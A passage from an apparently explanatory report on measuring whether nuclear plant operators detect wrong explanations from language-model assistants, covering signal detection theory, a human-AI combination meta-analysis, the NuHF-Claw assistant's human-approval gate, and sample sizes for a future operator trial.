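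Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, gives a way to describe that mechanism. Idaho National Laboratory's *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* proposes it for language models in nuclear power, where operators may trust an unreliable model or ignore a reliable one. Let $H$ be the share of right explanations that operators accept and $F$ the share of wrong ones. Their ability to tell the two apart is

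$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An operator who accepts everything more readily raises both $H$ and $F$, and $d'$ can stay the same. In this invented example it is about 1.1 in both columns:

| | Advice only | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 57% |
| Correct judgements if 10% of the advice is wrong | 78% | 85% |
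| Correct judgements if 50% of the advice is wrong | 70% | 66% |

When most of the advice is right, the explanations seem to help because overall accuracy rises by seven points, but operators also accept many more of the wrong answers. A vendor could truthfully report the improvement, even though a plant that bought the assistant would be at greater risk when it failed. A trial therefore has to report acceptance of right and wrong explanations separately.

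### People and AI against the better of the two

A larger body of evidence compares people who have AI help with whichever of the two does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, with 370 separate results from studies published between 2020 and 2023. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

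$$g=\frac{\text{average with both}-\text{average of the better one alone}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

with a small correction for sample size. A value of −0.23 means that the combination scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

| Comparison | Average $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the better one alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
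| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people did better with AI help than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Kim found the same pattern when a language model, rather than a person, considered a diagnostic tool's verdict. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect of explanations on the outcome.

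The row that applies to a control room depends on whether the operator or the AI system diagnoses better, which may differ from fault to fault. An experienced operator probably knows the plant's common faults better than a language model does and could gain from a second opinion. For a rare fault that a physical model identifies reliably, the operator's freedom to disagree may reduce accuracy. The experiments tested AI systems that predate most of today's models, and few of the tasks resembled plant operation, so the averages are not reliable forecasts.

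### Trials with plant operators

Studies with real crews are older than language models. In 2017, Vilim and colleagues tested a computerized operator support system with control-room crews. Argonne later used GPT-4 to add generated explanations to a diagnostic tool from the same line of research, but the published demonstration involved no crew.

Recent work on language models in nuclear control rooms tends to model the operator. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that helps operators follow emergency procedures on digital screens. They developed it on a simulator of China's high-temperature gas-cooled demonstration reactor. A neural network uses 33 plant parameters to identify what has happened, and other software maps each step of the written procedure to the screens and controls that step requires. This map restricts what the language model can propose.

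Two more programs then assess the proposal. One simulates an operator's attention, memory and reaction time to predict how long the steps will take and where the operator may get confused. The other uses a language model to estimate the probability of human error. If the combined risk exceeds a threshold, a "safety gate" allows the assistant only to make a suggestion, which a person must approve.

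The gate keeps authority with the operator, in line with CISA's guidance and EU law. But the operator has to judge suggestions when the software predicts that their judgement will be at its worst. An overloaded operator may simply approve a fluent suggestion. The abstract reports that the system anticipated lapses that the screens would cause, restrained unsafe recommendations and guided navigation. Finding out whether operators would reject a wrong suggestion would require tests with real operators instead of a simulated one.

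As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have measured whether plant operators notice when a language model's explanation is wrong. The Idaho paper calls methods for evaluating trust in these models an open area for research, and the programme for the NRC's 2026 conference included a session on human factors and AI in reactor operation, *Me, Myself, and AI*. A trial of whether operators notice wrong explanations could be run on training simulators. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are adding AI to them.

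Such a trial would have to include wrong explanations on purpose, and quite a lot of them. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of wrong explanations that operators accept under two designs, the number of judgements needed for each design is about

$$n=\frac{7.8\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell 40% from 57%, that comes to roughly 125 to 130 judgements of wrong explanations per design. With five from each operator, the trial would need about 50 operators in all, and more in practice because one person's five answers are not independent.

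Licensed operators are scarce and their simulator time is expensive, so researchers will want to show each of them more than five wrong explanations. But operators who see several wrong explanations in one afternoon will start to check every sentence, whereas a crew that has read 200 correct ones over a winter may not check the next one. A trial could partly correct for this by spreading a few wrong explanations over months of routine training and recording which instruments each operator looked at before accepting the text.
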